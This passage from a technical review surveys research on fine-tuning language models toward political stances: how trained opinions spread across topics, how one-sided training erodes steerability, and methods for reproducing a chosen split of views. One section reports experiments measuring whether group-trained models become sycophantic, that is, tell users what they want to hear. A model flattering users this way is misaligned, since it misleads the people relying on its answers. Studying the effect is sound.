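Models seem to link issues even when the training data covers only one. As described earlier, the left-leaning economics answers in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* shifted views on other subjects. Training on 200 right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 about as far to the right, by an average of 0.19. The training answers were in dry academic prose and didn't cover those other subjects. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity and inclusion consultant, shifted the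 model left by 0.15. Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, shifted much less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

The researchers suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person. The results fit this explanation better than a simple shift to the left or right. A model trained to discuss classical music like a snobbish professor became more conservative on several subjects but more left-wing on the environment. The model trained on right-leaning economics accepted racist claims more readily when they were phrased academically, but it resisted conspiracy theories.

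The person a model infers from its training data can be more extreme than anything in that data. A judge rated 28% of the answers from the model trained on right-leaning economics as extreme when it was asked open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", compared with 1% for the model trained on left-leaning economics and none for the original model.

Putting five of the training answers in the original model's system prompt reproduced most of fine-tuning's shift on economics but much less of its shift on other subjects. Describing a persona, such as an economist who emphasises market efficiency, strongly changed the model's tone but changed its politics less coherently. Training a persona may therefore give the model more unrequested opinions than prompting one does.

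Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in individual neurons. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics, then compared how strongly each neuron responded in the two versions. About 4.35% of neurons differed on all six topics, and Zhang and colleagues call these general political neurons. About another 0.65% were specific to particular topics.

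To test the neurons' effects, the researchers copied neuron activations from a right-leaning version into the original model while it wrote an answer. Copying the general neurons' activations moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right on every topic, whereas copying those of the topic-specific neurons mostly affected their own topic. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average. This is evidence that issues share some internal machinery, but most of the spread remained, so those neurons can't be the whole explanation.

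If a developer trains persona A only on arguments for votes at 16, it will probably acquire opinions on taxes and immigration too. Those opinions may be accurate for a party whose members agree on all three issues, but they would misrepresent a Conservative who supports votes at 16. Training each persona on several issues, including some on which its views are unusual, should leave fewer of its views for the model to infer. With unlabelled data from both sides, the effects on the model's general political leaning might instead roughly cancel out. None of these experiments trained one model on both sides, so they can't settle this.

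### Does training for a group make a model more sycophantic?

A model trained to express the opinions a group prefers might learn to tell users what they want to hear. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested this with 13 US demographic groups, such as Democrats, Republicans, men, women and people on low incomes. They rewrote survey questions as conversational ones and generated replies that each argued for one option without hedging. For each group, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for another option. They then trained a separate set of added weights for each group on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with both SFT and DPO. For comparison, they also named the group in a one-line prompt.

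On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, they checked how often each model favoured its own group's answer and how often it favoured another group's.

| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Naming the group had almost no effect. DPO moved the models' answers toward those of their own group without making other groups' answers more likely. These tests included no group label for the models trained with SFT and DPO, so the models had learned the group's stance as their default.

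Zhao and colleagues then measured sycophancy in seven ways, using questions that gave no hint of the user's background. They asked the model for advice on 200 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and scored how far it affirmed the poster, accepted the poster's account and avoided a plain verdict. They also asked factual questions, sometimes with a wrong belief in the prompt, and challenged the model's answers to see whether it would abandon correct ones.

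Group training did not make the models generally more sycophantic. After DPO, models trained on Democrats' answers affirmed the authors more in three of the four base models, while those trained on Republicans' answers affirmed them less in all four. Yet the Democrat-trained models were also less willing to accept the authors' accounts, and they gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. Increases and decreases like these largely cancel out in an overall score. The average size of the changes, ignoring direction, was twice their combined average.

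Some of these changes may reflect moral views rather than deference. A model that has learned a group's opinions about family duties will judge a family quarrel differently, regardless of any tendency to tell the author what they want to hear. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences between groups could partly be due to chance. For the clearest results, agreement across four base models makes that less likely.

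SFT made all 52 models more direct, by over a full point on a five-point scale, while DPO left directness nearly unchanged. SFT probably had this effect because every training reply took a side without hedging, whichever group it represented. If a developer trained one model on both Democrats' and Republicans' answers, their opposite effects on how much the model affirms people might cancel out, but the model would still become more direct because both sets of answers share that habit.

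The test also excluded users who reveal which side they are on. A model trained with persona labels might treat "I'm a Conservative" in a user's message as a label and answer as a Conservative would. That would look like sycophancy even if the model had only learned to match its answers to whichever group the prompt mentioned.

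## Can a system prompt still bring out the other side after training?

A model's default stance doesn't determine what it can argue on request. A model could support votes at 16 in every answer to a plain question and still write a good case against when instructed to in the system prompt. Another could split its default answers evenly but ignore the system prompt. Steerability therefore needs a separate test that uses the system prompt to request each side in turn.

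Widely used models are often easy to steer, whatever their default stance. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing essays, speeches and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals. With neutral prompts, no model wrote mostly opposing texts about any proposal. When the prompt called the proposal a bad idea, between 97% and 99% of the texts opposed it. OpenAI's model gave mostly neutral answers on 77 proposals by default, but 98% of its texts argued against the proposal when the prompt asked for that. The defaults are less certain than the steering results because some "neutral" prompts leaned toward support, such as one for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The study also put its requests in the user's message, not in a system prompt.

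A model's default stance still has some effect on what it writes when asked for the other side. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in English on eight models from 2024 and 212 issues. The more often GPT-4o mini wrote wholly positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote wholly negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.65). Hedging probably explains part of this pattern, since on 86 issues most of its negative texts also conceded something to the other side.

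A model that is balanced by default can also have a narrow range when prompted to take political sides. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test, first with no role and then as eight extreme political personas. GPT-4 and DeepSeek V2 were both close to the centre by default, but with the personas, GPT-4's answers covered 45% of the political map and DeepSeek V2's only 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned clearly left and liberal by default, yet it had the widest range, at 67%. These models differ in too many ways to show how training on stances affects steerability, so experiments that change only the training provide better evidence.

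### Training on one side only

The most detailed of these experiments used one-sided data, which makes them a useful comparison for mixed data. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models with SFT on their multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. They trained one copy of each model toward each side of six cultural values, such as individualism. The correct answer was always the one on that copy's side, and the prompt named no perspective.

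To test steerability, they put a principle in the system prompt, such as prioritising personal choice, and told the model that any answer inconsistent with it was wrong. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching option under each of two opposing principles. They also asked for free-text answers, which a judge scored from 1 to 7. A score of 4 is balanced, while 7 is fully on the trained side when measuring the default, or fully on the requested side when measuring steering. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 on questions outside the training data. The recognition test and the last column are explained below.

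| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability, multiple choice | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steering, both sides | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Multiple-choice steerability almost disappeared. It had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates, and it ended at about 1% even on questions about work and family, two topics the training data left out. The model chose the trained side whichever principle it was given, so it still gave the requested answer about half the time despite a steerability score of 0.9%.

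Free-text steering weakened much less. When the prompt asked for the untrained side, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of balanced. Shortly before the end of training, the models chose the requested option under both principles on only 0.7% of questions, but they still scored 4.89 when they argued for the untrained side in their own words. GPT-4.1 mini's free-text steerability also stayed high until the last two checkpoints, when it declined.

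Much of the loss therefore seems tied to the multiple-choice format, the only one the models trained on, so a developer who trains on multiple-choice surveys and wants essays has less reason to worry. But training on one-sided essays could damage free-text steering as badly as training on one-sided choices damaged multiple-choice steering. Dierking and colleagues did not test this.

Preference training gives a clearer example of a model that keeps most of its steerability despite a one-sided default. In the DPO runs by Dierking and colleagues, the default collapsed at every β. But GPT-4.1 mini's steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest KL penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% with the weakest (β = 0.05). A developer who checked only the default would have seen almost no difference between these two models.

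Steering can also weaken when the default leans only slightly towards the trained side. After RLHF on Llama 3.1 with β = 0.1, the multiple-choice default was 57% on the trained side, but free-text steering had fallen to 4.31. At β = 0.001, the default was 92% and free-text steering was better, at 5.38. Nearly a third of the free-text answers were malformed at both settings, so general damage to the models may explain part of the decline.

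### Can't or won't?

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two reasons why steering might fail. In a "can't" failure, the model can't identify which answer fits the requested view, while in a "won't" failure it can but gives the other answer anyway. For example, if a model is asked to oppose votes at 16, a "can't" failure means it can't identify which of two arguments an opponent would make, and a "won't" failure means it can but still argues in favour.

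To separate the two, they showed the model a principle and both options, and asked which option fitted the principle better. They stressed in the prompt that the question was not about the model's own preference. They counted a question as recognised only if the model was right for both principles. Recognition fell along with steerability, and the model did not recognise most of the questions on which steering failed. On a smaller number, it recognised the right answer but did not give it. They conclude that "can't" failures were much more common.

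They then trained the collapsed Llama models further, using only recognition questions with each principle matched to its correct answer. Steerability rose to 95%, although the training included no steering prompts. In ten of the twelve runs, the models still defaulted to the trained side on at least 92% of questions, but the share fell to 74% in one run and 35% in another. Free-text steering ended slightly better than before any training, but on average 13% of the free-text answers were invalid, and in one run 79% were.

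The recovery doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. The remedy could also have worked without reversing the original cause.

The recognition scores have another possible explanation. A model that guessed at random would be right for both principles on 25% of questions, but the collapsed models were right for both on only 11%. They were probably choosing the trained option whichever principle the prompt named. A model that always did this would score zero even if it understood both views perfectly. The free-text answers support this reading, since the models could still argue for the untrained side. Recognition training would break the habit because the untrained option is correct half the time.

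A second experiment further weakens the link between recognition and steerability. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT runs on 719 political questions from Pew surveys, on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 toward each group's answers.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
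|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |

Here SFT raised recognition while steerability fell, so a loss of recognition can't explain the decline. Recognition training still improved both recognition and steerability, and the model's default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. These questions are more like votes at 16 than everyday decisions are, and one-sided training did much less damage. But steerability also started much lower. Before training, the model gave the liberal answer to 82% of the questions and often failed to switch sides when asked.

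### Training on many answer distributions

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied steerability across a much wider range of tasks. They define in-context steerability as a model's ability to use new information in the prompt to override what it would otherwise produce. This information can be an instruction or a set of examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions. They distinguish this from using examples to bring out knowledge the model already has, as when a few translated sentences show that the task is translation.

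The first experiment compared the pretrained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned versions released by their developers. Most of the tasks involved predicting answers that vary from person to person. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. But on eight ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the instruction-tuned models could still learn from examples, but they were worse at using them to predict a particular person's answers.

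Instruction tuning also made models worse at matching distributions in 20 of 21 comparisons. The researchers gave each model a description and a question, then compared its probabilities for the possible answers with the true distribution, which usually came from a group of people. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over seven datasets and three models, was 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the instruction-tuned models giving too much probability to a few answers.

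As a remedy, Spectrum Tuning trains a model on more than 90 tasks built from over 40 data sources, including survey responses, individual chat preferences, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many examples in random order. The model trains for one epoch, with the usual SFT loss on the outputs of all the examples.

If a training sequence held one person's answers to a survey about the voting age, the model would predict the first answer from the description alone, so the loss would be lowest if its probabilities matched the split among everyone the description fits. After several answers, the model could infer roughly what that person thinks and adjust its next prediction. Training therefore rewards both a divided default and the ability to move away from it. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers removed the description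 and left the first answer out of the loss, so the model had to rely on the examples alone.

The researchers tested the method on datasets from sources not used in training. In 21 comparisons with pretrained models, it matched the target distribution better in 10, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. The average divergence fell to 0.069. Starting from instruction-tuned models gave the same average, so ordinary instruction tuning had not permanently destroyed the ability to match a distribution.

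The gains in steerability were smaller. On multiple-choice tasks, accuracy was better than the pretrained model's in 3 of 15 comparisons, worse in 2 and about the same in the rest. The probabilities improved more, with a lower loss in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The method mostly preserved the steerability that pretrained models already had.

Training data may not need to contain disagreement for a model to be steerable. Sorensen and colleagues trained some models on 3,900 sequences from tasks that test knowledge and ability, and others on the same number from their own collection. The models trained on their collection matched distributions more closely, with an average divergence of 0.086 compared with 0.111, but the two groups were almost equally steerable. Varied answers helped the models match distributions, while the format, with many examples in each sequence, may have done more for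 steerability.

### Does a 50/50 split preserve access to both sides?

None of these experiments trained a model on an unlabelled 50/50 split and then tested whether a system prompt could bring out either side, so the answer has to be inferred. A simple calculation shows why mixed data should do less damage than one-sided data.

Suppose a system prompt that asks for one side raises the log-odds of that side by 3. A model that is evenly split by default would then take the requested side 95% of the time. Suppose also that SFT shifts the model's default to match the split in the training data but leaves the effect of the prompt unchanged.

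| Training split (for/against) | Default in favour | Argues against when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 95% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 83% |
| 95/5 | 95% | 51% |
| 99/1 | 99% | 17% |

If the training data contains no opposing answers, the loss keeps falling as the model's default rate of taking the trained side approaches 100%, so longer training keeps making a system prompt that asks for the other side less effective. This fits the steady decline in steerability under one-sided SFT. It also implies that a modest share of opposing answers could preserve most of a model's steerability.

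The calculation leaves out a good deal, because training can evidently change both a model's default stance and how much weight it gives to the prompt. After recognition training, Llama 3.1 kept a strongly one-sided default but followed instructions to take either side, which couldn't happen if the strength of an instruction were fixed.

The best evidence that training on both sides helps comes from data in which the prompt determines the answer, which encourages the model to use the prompt. In recognition training, the correct option depends on the principle in the prompt. The Swiss model trained with party labels could present different parties' views on new issues. *Inoculation Prompting* also found that a system prompt similar to the one used in training could bring back behaviour that the model rarely showed by default.

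Unlabelled data, such as the 1,000 voting-age answers, has prompts that name no perspective, so SFT doesn't directly teach the model to ignore one. But if a developer attaches varied personas to the prompts and assigns the sides at random, the loss is lowest when the persona has no effect on the stance. The model could then still take each side equally often by default but lose the ability to argue a particular side on request, even though it was trained on both in equal amounts.

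If each question has answers on only one side, the model could become hard to steer on every question, even if the dataset as a whole is balanced. Preference training carries a similar risk when labels are divided, because a small majority can still produce a one-sided default.

Mixed data could even improve steerability in a model that starts out neutral or refuses to take sides. Five hundred arguments against votes at 16 would show it how to make a case it previously declined to make. A direct test would train one copy of a model on 1,000 supporting answers, another on 500 from each side, and a third on the same amount of neutral text, then ask all three to argue each side in free text. The third copy is needed because fine-tuning on almost anything may weaken a model's response to system prompts, and without that copy one could mistake this general loss for an effect of the stances.

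## How can a model be trained to show a chosen split?

The simplest way to give a model a chosen split is to fine-tune it on answers in that proportion. If a developer wants 70% of answers to support letting 16-year-olds vote, they can use SFT on 700 supporting and 300 opposing answers, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that split. But later preference training can push a modest majority close to 100%, and a developer who has only comparisons between answers may not know the right proportion. Several methods change the training objective to address these problems.

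### Choosing a stance before writing

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, introduced Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which divides each answer into two steps. The model first writes a belief, such as "somewhat good job" in reply to a question about the European Union's climate policy. It then writes an answer expressing that belief. Each belief opens with one of six special tokens, which stand for different degrees of agreement. If b is the belief, the probability of an answer y is

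π(y | x) = Σ π(b | x) × π(y | x, b), summed over the beliefs.

The first factor determines how common each stance is, and the second determines how the model argues for it, so a developer can train the two separately.

Training starts from an SFT model and combines two losses. The calibration loss is

KL(π(b₀ | x), q) − log π(b | x),

where b₀ is the belief's opening token and q is the target distribution. The first term compares the model's probabilities for all six tokens with the whole target at once, and the second is the usual SFT loss on the belief. The other loss is DPO with the belief added to the prompt:

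−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x, b_w)/π_ref(y_w | x, b_w)] − β log [π(y_l | x, b_w)/π_ref(y_l | x, b_w)] ),

where b_w is the belief that the preferred answer expresses. In ordinary DPO, a supporter and an opponent who label the same two answers push the model in opposite directions. Here the supporter's label applies only after a supportive belief and the opponent's only after an opposing one, so the two no longer conflict.

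The method needs a target distribution for each question and an answer for each belief. Yao and colleagues took survey questions and national results for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa from the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. They used GPT-3.5 to reword each question in various styles and write an answer for every option. For each preferred answer, they drew a belief with probability proportional to its share of the country's results. For the rejected answer, they picked one of the other beliefs at random. They trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on about 5,000 to 14,000 examples per country, and Pythia, which has 2.8 billion, on about 55,000 to 177,000. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the target.

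| Country | Model | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

On a two-option question, a distance of 0.12 roughly corresponds to an even split becoming 65/35, and 0.07 to an even split becoming 59/41. GPT-4o, with five examples in its prompt, scored above 0.5, but the researchers ran it at temperature 0, where it can't show a split.

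SFT on data containing every belief equally often stayed further from the target than SFT on the real proportions, so training on the real proportions had taught the models something about how common each belief was. Ordinary SFT stopped improving once its loss levelled off. DPO moved away from the target early in training, while GDPO kept getting closer.

Most of GDPO's success came from its calibration loss. Used alone, this loss brought the model much closer to the target, whereas the belief-conditioned DPO loss alone did not. Like the loss used with SubPOP, the calibration loss uses the whole distribution for each question, so some of GDPO's lead over SFT may come from less noisy training data and could shrink if SFT had more examples.

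Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to its reward margins. The margin is β times the change in log-odds between the preferred and rejected answers. During DPO, it rose when the preferred answer expressed the most common belief, but was negative and kept falling when that answer expressed the least common one. Under GDPO, it rose in both cases. The DPO loss should produce a negative margin for a minority view, but a small β magnifies the effect on the odds. At the β of 0.1 they used, the odds of an answer that 30% of labellers prefer would fall by a factor of nearly 4,800.

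The models trained with SFT and DPO also wrote a belief before each answer, and the distances in the table describe that belief, not the argument that follows. A judge found that GDPO's answers expressed the stated belief only 47% to 63% of the time, compared with 35% to 47% for SFT. A model could therefore state beliefs in the right proportions but argue for different ones. Both models tested were small and old, and a current one would probably follow its stated belief more reliably. A second test used Amazon reviews of 692 films and treated the star rating as the belief. GDPO again came closest to the target, and its text matched the rating most often.

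GDPO took only 16% longer than DPO for each pass through the data. Its main drawbacks are that each group needs its own model and that the developer has to know which belief each training answer expresses. Later methods have relaxed the second requirement by identifying the stance from the finished text or by estimating the split from unlabelled comparisons.

### Rewarding whichever stance is too rare

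Dierking and colleagues take the first route with stance-distribution matching (SDM). It lets a developer train a model for some reward, such as clear writing, while keeping its stances near a target. The objective gains a second penalty:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − κ × KL(s ‖ q),

where s is the share of the model's answers taking each stance, q is the target and κ is the weight of the new penalty. (The paper writes both weights as inverses.)

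They prove that, for a single prompt, the best policy changes only how common each stance is. Among the answers on one side, the proportions are the same as under ordinary RLHF, so the model can still learn to write the best arguments for each position. The share of each stance is a geometric interpolation between the reward-optimal share and the target:

s ∝ s_RLHF^(1 − a) × q^a, where a = κ/(β + κ).

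Suppose ordinary RLHF would give a 90/10 split, the target is 50/50 and the two weights are equal, so a = 0.5. Before rescaling, the two sides get √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22, a ratio of three to one. Rescaling gives a 75/25 split. If κ is instead nine times β, the split is about 55/45.

The new penalty matters most when β is small. Suppose the reference model is evenly split and one side's answers all have a reward 0.2 higher than the other's. At β = 0.01, ordinary RLHF would produce the lower-reward side about twice in a billion answers. Adding a 50/50 target with κ = 1 brings the split to 55/45. Dierking and colleagues used these values of β and κ in their experiments.

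Two language models act as judges. The first rates each question from 0 to 3 by how differently people at the two ends of a value would answer it, and only questions rated 2 or 3 count toward the target. The model being trained then writes eight answers to each of eight questions. The second judge places each relevant answer on a scale from 1 to 7, or marks it as malformed.

A running tally of roughly the last 256 answers estimates the model's current share of each stance. Each new answer receives a bonus of κ × ln(q/s), where q is the target share for its stance and s is the current share. With κ = 1, if 80% of recent answers were in favour and the target is 50%, another answer in favour gets −0.47 and an answer against gets +0.92. Malformed answers score lower than any usable answer.

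The tally pools all the relevant questions because estimating a separate split for each would take many more samples. This makes the guarantee much weaker, because a model can meet a pooled 50/50 target exactly and still be one-sided on every question. The 75/25 calculation holds only for the version with a separate target for each prompt, which Dierking and colleagues analysed but did not run.

In each of two reported preliminary runs on Llama 3 8B, a reward model favoured one side of one cultural value, while the target applied to another value.

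| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded value | Competition | Indulgence |
| Default on the rewarded side | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| Value with a target | Attitudes to authority | Individualism |
| KL divergence from the target | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

In the first run, the answers on authority went from mostly one side to two clear groups, as intended. In the second, the main change was a fall in neutral answers from 24% to 14%, although the target was 0%. Many of the individualism questions also touched on indulgence, so the reward model pulled the answers to them toward one side.

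The runs show that training can move the split of free-text stances while raising an unrelated reward. They are weak evidence beyond that, because the same judge guided the training and measured the result. The reported distributions also pool the questions, so they can't show whether the model expressed both sides of any single question.

### Changing the penalty instead

Other researchers have tried to make preference training reproduce the labellers' own split, with no separate target. Xiao and colleagues drop the KL penalty and maximise the average of

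r(x, y) − log π(y | x).

The average of −log π is the entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. With two answers, this objective is highest when the model's log-odds equal the reward gap. If a share p of labellers preferred one answer, a well-fitted reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the model gives each answer exactly as often as labellers preferred it, and the reference model has no influence. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only bonus of its kind that produces this match for every set of rewards, apart from terms that don't change the optimum.

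The plain version produced unreadable text, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the entropy bonus encourages a model to spread probability over them. A model with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each word. The researchers therefore kept the entropy bonus only for answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and used the usual KL penalty for the rest.

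The revised method only partly worked. On pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B, the average KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. With the rewards multiplied by ten, it fell from 1.53 to 1.33. These are still large errors. A model that always chose an answer to which the reward model gave only a 21% chance would have a divergence of 1.57. The average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens in the first comparison, perhaps because the entropy bonus can be larger for longer texts.

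Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate the two jobs of the KL penalty. Their objective is

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model,

where α controls variety and β controls how closely the text resembles what the reference model would write. For two answers, the best policy has odds of

[π_ref(for)/π_ref(against)]^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Setting α to 1 stops training from magnifying the majority, and a small β then leaves the reference model little influence. Take the earlier example of a reference model that argues in favour 80% of the time and labellers who are 45% in favour. Ordinary RLHF gave 77% at β = 1 and 35% at β = 0.1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the result is 48%. A DPO version needs no reward model, only the usual comparisons:

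−log σ( α log [π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] − β log [π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model with β = 0.1 and ratios from 1 to 11. They compared it with a DPO model sampled at a high token temperature, using nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. On all nine, their model's answers were more varied for a given quality. Quality still declined at high ratios, and the best results came from the middle of the range. Proportional answers require a ratio of 10, so a developer may have to accept some tilt toward the majority to get better writing.

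Both remedies match preferences between individual texts, which can distort the split between stances. Suppose there are 30 different acceptable answers in favour of votes at 16 and 10 against, and all 40 have the same reward. A policy that matches those rewards gives each answer a probability of 1/40, so it argues in favour 75% of the time even if the labellers are evenly divided. SDM avoids this because its target applies to stances, regardless of how many ways there are to word each one.

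### Estimating the split from comparisons

GDPO and SDM both need a target split, but when there are more than two answers, pairwise comparisons don't directly show how many people favour each one. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate these shares without knowing which group any labeller belongs to.

Each answer gets a score, u, which is the share of labellers who chose it over the rival it does worst against. Anyone whose favourite is that answer would choose it over every rival, so its share of first choices can't be larger than u. The policy then gives each answer a probability equal to its u divided by the sum of all the u values.

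In the earlier example, three of five labellers ranked the voting ages 16, 17, 18 and the other two ranked them 17, 18, 16. The worst results are 60% for 16, 40% for 17 and 0% for 18. The policy recommends 16 in 60% of its answers and 17 in 40%, the same split as the labellers' first choices. A model given ordinary preference training on the same comparisons recommended 17 about 95% of the time.

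With two answers the method is always exact, but a developer could get the same result by counting the labels and running SFT at that proportion. With three or more, the method can produce the wrong split. Suppose half the labellers rank three answers in the order for, neutral, against, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison ends in a tie, so the policy gives each answer a third, although nobody's first choice is neutral. No algorithm could do better from the comparisons alone, because the same ties could also arise if half the labellers put the neutral answer first and the rest were evenly divided between the two sides. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method using only comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proper share.

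The experiments compared the method with DPO on Qwen2.5 3B. The score is the share the model gives an answer divided by that answer's share of first choices. It is taken for the worst-served group, and 1 is perfect. The win rate is how often labellers would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Test | Score, proportional method | Score, DPO | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO |
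|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour, ten options | 0.09 | 0.00 | 62% | 86% |
| Level of expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 76% | 77% |
| Writing style | 0.50 | 0.38 | 84% | 85% |

The gains are small, and even in the best case one group received only half its share. The colour preferences were simulated, and in the other two tests GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, which added noise. For now, the method's main contribution is theoretical.

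### Plain fine-tuning, or a correction afterwards

These methods differ in what they require and in what their split describes.

| Method | What the developer needs | What the split describes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | Answers in the chosen proportions | Answers to each prompt |
| GDPO | A target and an answer for each belief | The belief written first |
| SDM | A target, a reward model and two judges | Stances across a set of questions |
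| Entropy methods | Comparisons by divided labellers | Individual texts |
| Proportional alignment | Comparisons among the same answers | Labellers' first choices |
| Correction after training | A few known human distributions | A reported distribution, not the text |

Only Yao and colleagues compared their method with SFT on answers in the target proportions, and SFT was a strong baseline. With the larger dataset, SFT on answers that opened with a belief got within 0.12 to 0.14 of the target, without the calibration loss or a second stage of training. In survey experiments with up to millions of answers, Skobelev and colleagues found typical errors of 6 to 11 percentage points. SFT is probably the first method to try when a developer has enough answers. The other methods are more useful when the model also needs preference training, or when the only data is comparisons.

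A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its output. Kambhatla and colleagues collected answer distributions from 15 models on three surveys and fitted a regression that converts a model's share for each option into the human share. The corrected distributions were closer to the human ones in 94.8% of settings, and the average gain was 16.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Between one and ten known human distributions were enough to fit the regression, though the correction made results worse for some demographic groups. For someone who only wants to predict a poll, this takes far less work than retraining, but it doesn't change what the model writes.

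For free text, the equivalent is to discard some of the answers. If 90% of a model's answers are in favour and the target is 50/50, a program can keep every answer against and one in nine of those in favour. This takes five drafts for each answer kept, or 500 if only one answer in 1,000 is against. Picking the side at random outside the model and putting it in the prompt takes much less computation, as long as the model is still steerable. The developer then controls the requested split exactly and can change it without any training.

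### Should a model take sides at random?

All of these methods can produce a model that argues for one side in one answer and the other side in the next. This behaviour is clearly right for a simulated survey, where each answer represents one respondent, but much less clearly right for an assistant that answers people's questions.

When asked about the European Union's response to climate change, Yao and colleagues' GDPO model called the EU's policies a complete failure. In the survey, 8% of respondents thought the EU was doing a very bad job, while 56% thought it was doing a somewhat good one. The researchers present the answer as a sign that the model can represent minorities fairly. It might do so over thousands of conversations, but the person who asked would see one unusual opinion, with no hint that most respondents disagreed or that the next user might be told the opposite.

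The argument for random answers is that, across all users, they present each view in proportion to how many people hold it. Slocum and colleagues worry that a model which nearly always gives the majority's view will reinforce it as more people rely on such models for information. An answer that presents both sides avoids this, but it can make a 90/10 division of opinion look even.

Proportional answers can also be defended as fair. The rule that social choice theorists call random dictatorship picks one person at random and adopts that person's first choice, so each group has influence in proportion to its size. Kim and colleagues point out that under majority rule, a tiny change in opinion around 50% can switch every answer to the other side, while the same change barely affects the answers under a proportional rule.

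But an answer that presents both sides can also include how common each view is. Adding a sentence such as "about 55% of people support the change and 45% oppose it" removes its main weakness. With random answers, a user would need to ask about 400 times to distinguish a 55/45 split from an even one. Xiao and colleagues motivate their method with a restaurant chain that has to choose between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether its customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. A model that stated the figure would serve the chain better.

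Reliable figures don't exist for most questions, and a model may state them wrongly. Random answers don't avoid the first problem, because a developer needs the same figures to set the target for a random split. Gong and colleagues found that models tend to state a population's opinions more accurately than they reproduce them through repeated answers.

The two goals also give different results when a compromise answer is available. Suppose 45% of people most want an answer in favour, 45% an answer against and 10% a neutral one, and everyone on either side prefers the neutral answer to the opposing one. The neutral answer beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so majority rule would always choose it, while a proportional model would give it only 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group a share and always choose an option that beats all the others.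 A developer therefore has to decide whether the model should reflect people's first choices or give the answer most of them would accept.

For an assistant, the second seems the better choice when somebody asks a plain question about votes at 16, because that person wants to understand the issue and gains little from a model that is representative on average. Picking a side at random makes more sense when the task requires a commitment, such as a request for a persuasive speech that doesn't specify a position. If the model always picked the same side, every student who made that request would get a speech for it.
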